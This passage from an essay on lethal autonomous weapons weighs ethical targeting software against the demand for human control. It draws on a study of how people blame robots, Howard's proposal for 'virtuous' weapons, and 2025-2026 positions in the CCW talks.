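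The software could still sway voters, engineers or officers who have doubts. Fleischman cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a case where technological superiority made a government readier to go to war, but also notes that the invading forces had few ground robots or drones. The example therefore provides little evidence about robots and none about ethical software. Researchers could test the causal claim directly by describing the same weapon to two groups of people, telling only one group about its ethical software, and comparing their support for using it.

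No such experiment could settle the moral claim, which depends on whether a killer must act for the right reasons or be able to bear duties. Most philosophers who think a killer must do so also admit that saving enough lives could outweigh their objection. If they are right, the first premise is too strong. Software that prevented many wrongful deaths could help to justify using a weapon, even though it gave the weapon no authority of its own.

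### How people judge a robot that kills

Matthias Scheutz, who joined Arnold in criticising moral Turing tests, has also studied with the psychologist Bertram Malle whether people judge a robot's lethal decision as they would judge a person's. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, they gave 199 online participants a story set in a coal mine. A train with no brakes is about to kill four miners. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, can divert it onto a side track, where hitting a lone miner would slow it down and save the four. Participants read that the agent had either diverted the train or done nothing. They then said whether this was morally wrong and rated the agent's blame from 0 to 100.

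In an earlier study, the lone miner's death was a side effect of saving the others, but in the new story it was the means of saving them. The table shows how many people called each decision wrong.

| | Diverting the train | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human, earlier study | 49% | 15% |
| Robot, earlier study | 13% | 30% |
| Human and robot together, new study | 36% | 16% |

In the new study, people judged the human and the robot similarly. They blamed both more for diverting the train (41.6 on average) than for doing nothing (21.5). With only about 50 people in each version, the study could have missed a modest difference between the two agents, though probably not one as large as in the earlier study.

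The order of the questions also affected the answers. When participants judged the repairman first, 14 per cent called his inaction wrong, but 35 per cent did after judging a robot that had also done nothing. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people may expect more of a human after seeing a machine do nothing.

The taxi driver's death would be a side effect, so the earlier study matches the convoy case more closely. It suggests that the public might forgive a drone more readily than a pilot for killing him, which would give some support to the smoke-screen charge. But Scheutz and Malle acknowledge that the earlier story was ambiguous and that the new one also stressed saving lives more, which might explain the different results. Neither story involved a war or described the robot as having ethical software.

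### Virtuous weapons

The philosopher Don Howard accepts much of Arkin's case and wants to go further. His *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that critics overlook the moral gains that autonomous weapons could bring. One example is the 2015 American attack on the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. He says a drone built to Arkin's design, with the hospital's coordinates in its memory, would not have fired unless a person overrode it.

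That is plausible if somebody had loaded the right coordinates. But the same check could have warned the human crew, so the example supports putting restraints in weapons but not letting weapons choose their targets. The smoke-screen charge is much weaker against software that adds a check to a human decision than against software that replaces the decision.

Howard also argues that autonomous weapons would have the benefit of sparing drone operators psychological harm. Operators may watch a target and his family for hours, and many suffer from post-traumatic stress. Schwarz would see sparing them this distress as a loss, because people who decide to kill should have to wrestle with what they are doing. Both points have some force, since an operator's distress is bad for her but may also make her more careful.

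Howard wants machines to learn good moral habits, as children do, in addition to following Arkin's rules, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. Arkin objects that such a machine could not explain its choices and that its operator could not reliably predict them. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and often invent their reasons afterwards. This is a fair point about people, but an inquiry into the taxi driver's death needs the real reason for the strike, and an army can copy one machine's bad habit into thousands of others.

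Howard doesn't expect software alone to make the weapons legitimate. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol already requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Howard would add detailed standards for each kind of weapon, realistic tests, and certificates that states file with a body such as the UN. A missile that attacks tanks would need only to tell types of vehicle apart, while a robot guarding a checkpoint would need far more. Howard admits that few states confirm they carry out the reviews and that some reviews are perfunctory. Under this proposal, each state would still certify its own weapons.

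### If armies will build them anyway

Another reply is that autonomous weapons are coming whatever ethicists do, so engineers should make them as restrained as possible. Fleischman quotes the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who wrote in 2013 that automation would advance in small steps and was "frankly inevitable". They also thought it would be a mistake to give up real reductions in harm just so there was always a person to hold accountable.

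Fleischman answers that calling the weapons inevitable is a way of heading off a ban before anyone has tried one. The treaty against anti-personnel landmines had 162 member countries by 2014, though the United States and China had refused to join. So a ban can win wide support even if major military powers don't join.

Weapons that choose their own targets already exist, which makes the argument from inevitability stronger than it was in 2013. That argument is a good reason to add restraints to weapons an army would use anyway, but not to build weapons it would otherwise have done without. The armies most likely to kill civilians are also probably the least likely to install ethical software.

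### What governments ask for

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, states that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes having a person assess the legal obligations. It also says states should limit a weapon's targets, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. The delegates had agreed on this wording only provisionally.

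These limits are the kind that make a weapon an implicit ethical agent. The draft does not reduce the need for human control when a weapon has a higher grade. Under the draft, a weapon also should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, including by learning during the mission. That would restrict the weapon's ability to change its own rules, which Floridi and Sanders require of a moral agent, and rule out some versions of Howard's moral learners.

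The draft doesn't require a person to assess each strike. A commander could assess the convoy mission once, before launch, and leave the drone to respond to the taxi. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Otherwise a government might argue that software could supply the control.

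The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must fulfil the legal obligations however sophisticated the weapon is, because the law binds the humans using it and not the machine. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That limit would rule out attacking a bus that carried troops in the morning, which may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. An autonomous drone could still attack a convoy of military trucks, so commanders would need other limits to protect civilians nearby, such as a taxi driver.

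The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough and oppose a new binding treaty, ThePrint reported in March 2026. China proposed in 2022 to ban only a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons, including lethal ones that nobody can stop and that learn in ways people did not expect. If a weapon must have all the features on China's list to count as unacceptable, any weapon with an off-switch would escape the ban.

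The Holy See takes a much stricter view. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. That would exclude even a full ethical agent.

None of these positions gives a weapon credit for ethical software. The closest to an exception may be a working paper Brazil submitted in 2025, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Judging by its title, the paper proposes a technical standard for "ethically driven" robots as a building block for confidence-building measures and for developing and using autonomous weapons. Ethical software could also help a government indirectly, because the draft forbids weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and a government might cite a governor as evidence that its weapon can comply.

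Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, warns that delegates have focused so much on legal compliance that they risk playing down human control. Moor's distinction applies again here, because a weapon's compliance depends on how competently it acts, whereas human control is about who has the authority to decide.

On 21 November 2026, the treaty's 128 member states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. The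 conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the next stage should establish which weapons the law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. Governments that want to keep a weapon will then have a reason to present its ethical software as a safeguard, and the other delegates will have to decide whether the software counts as human control.
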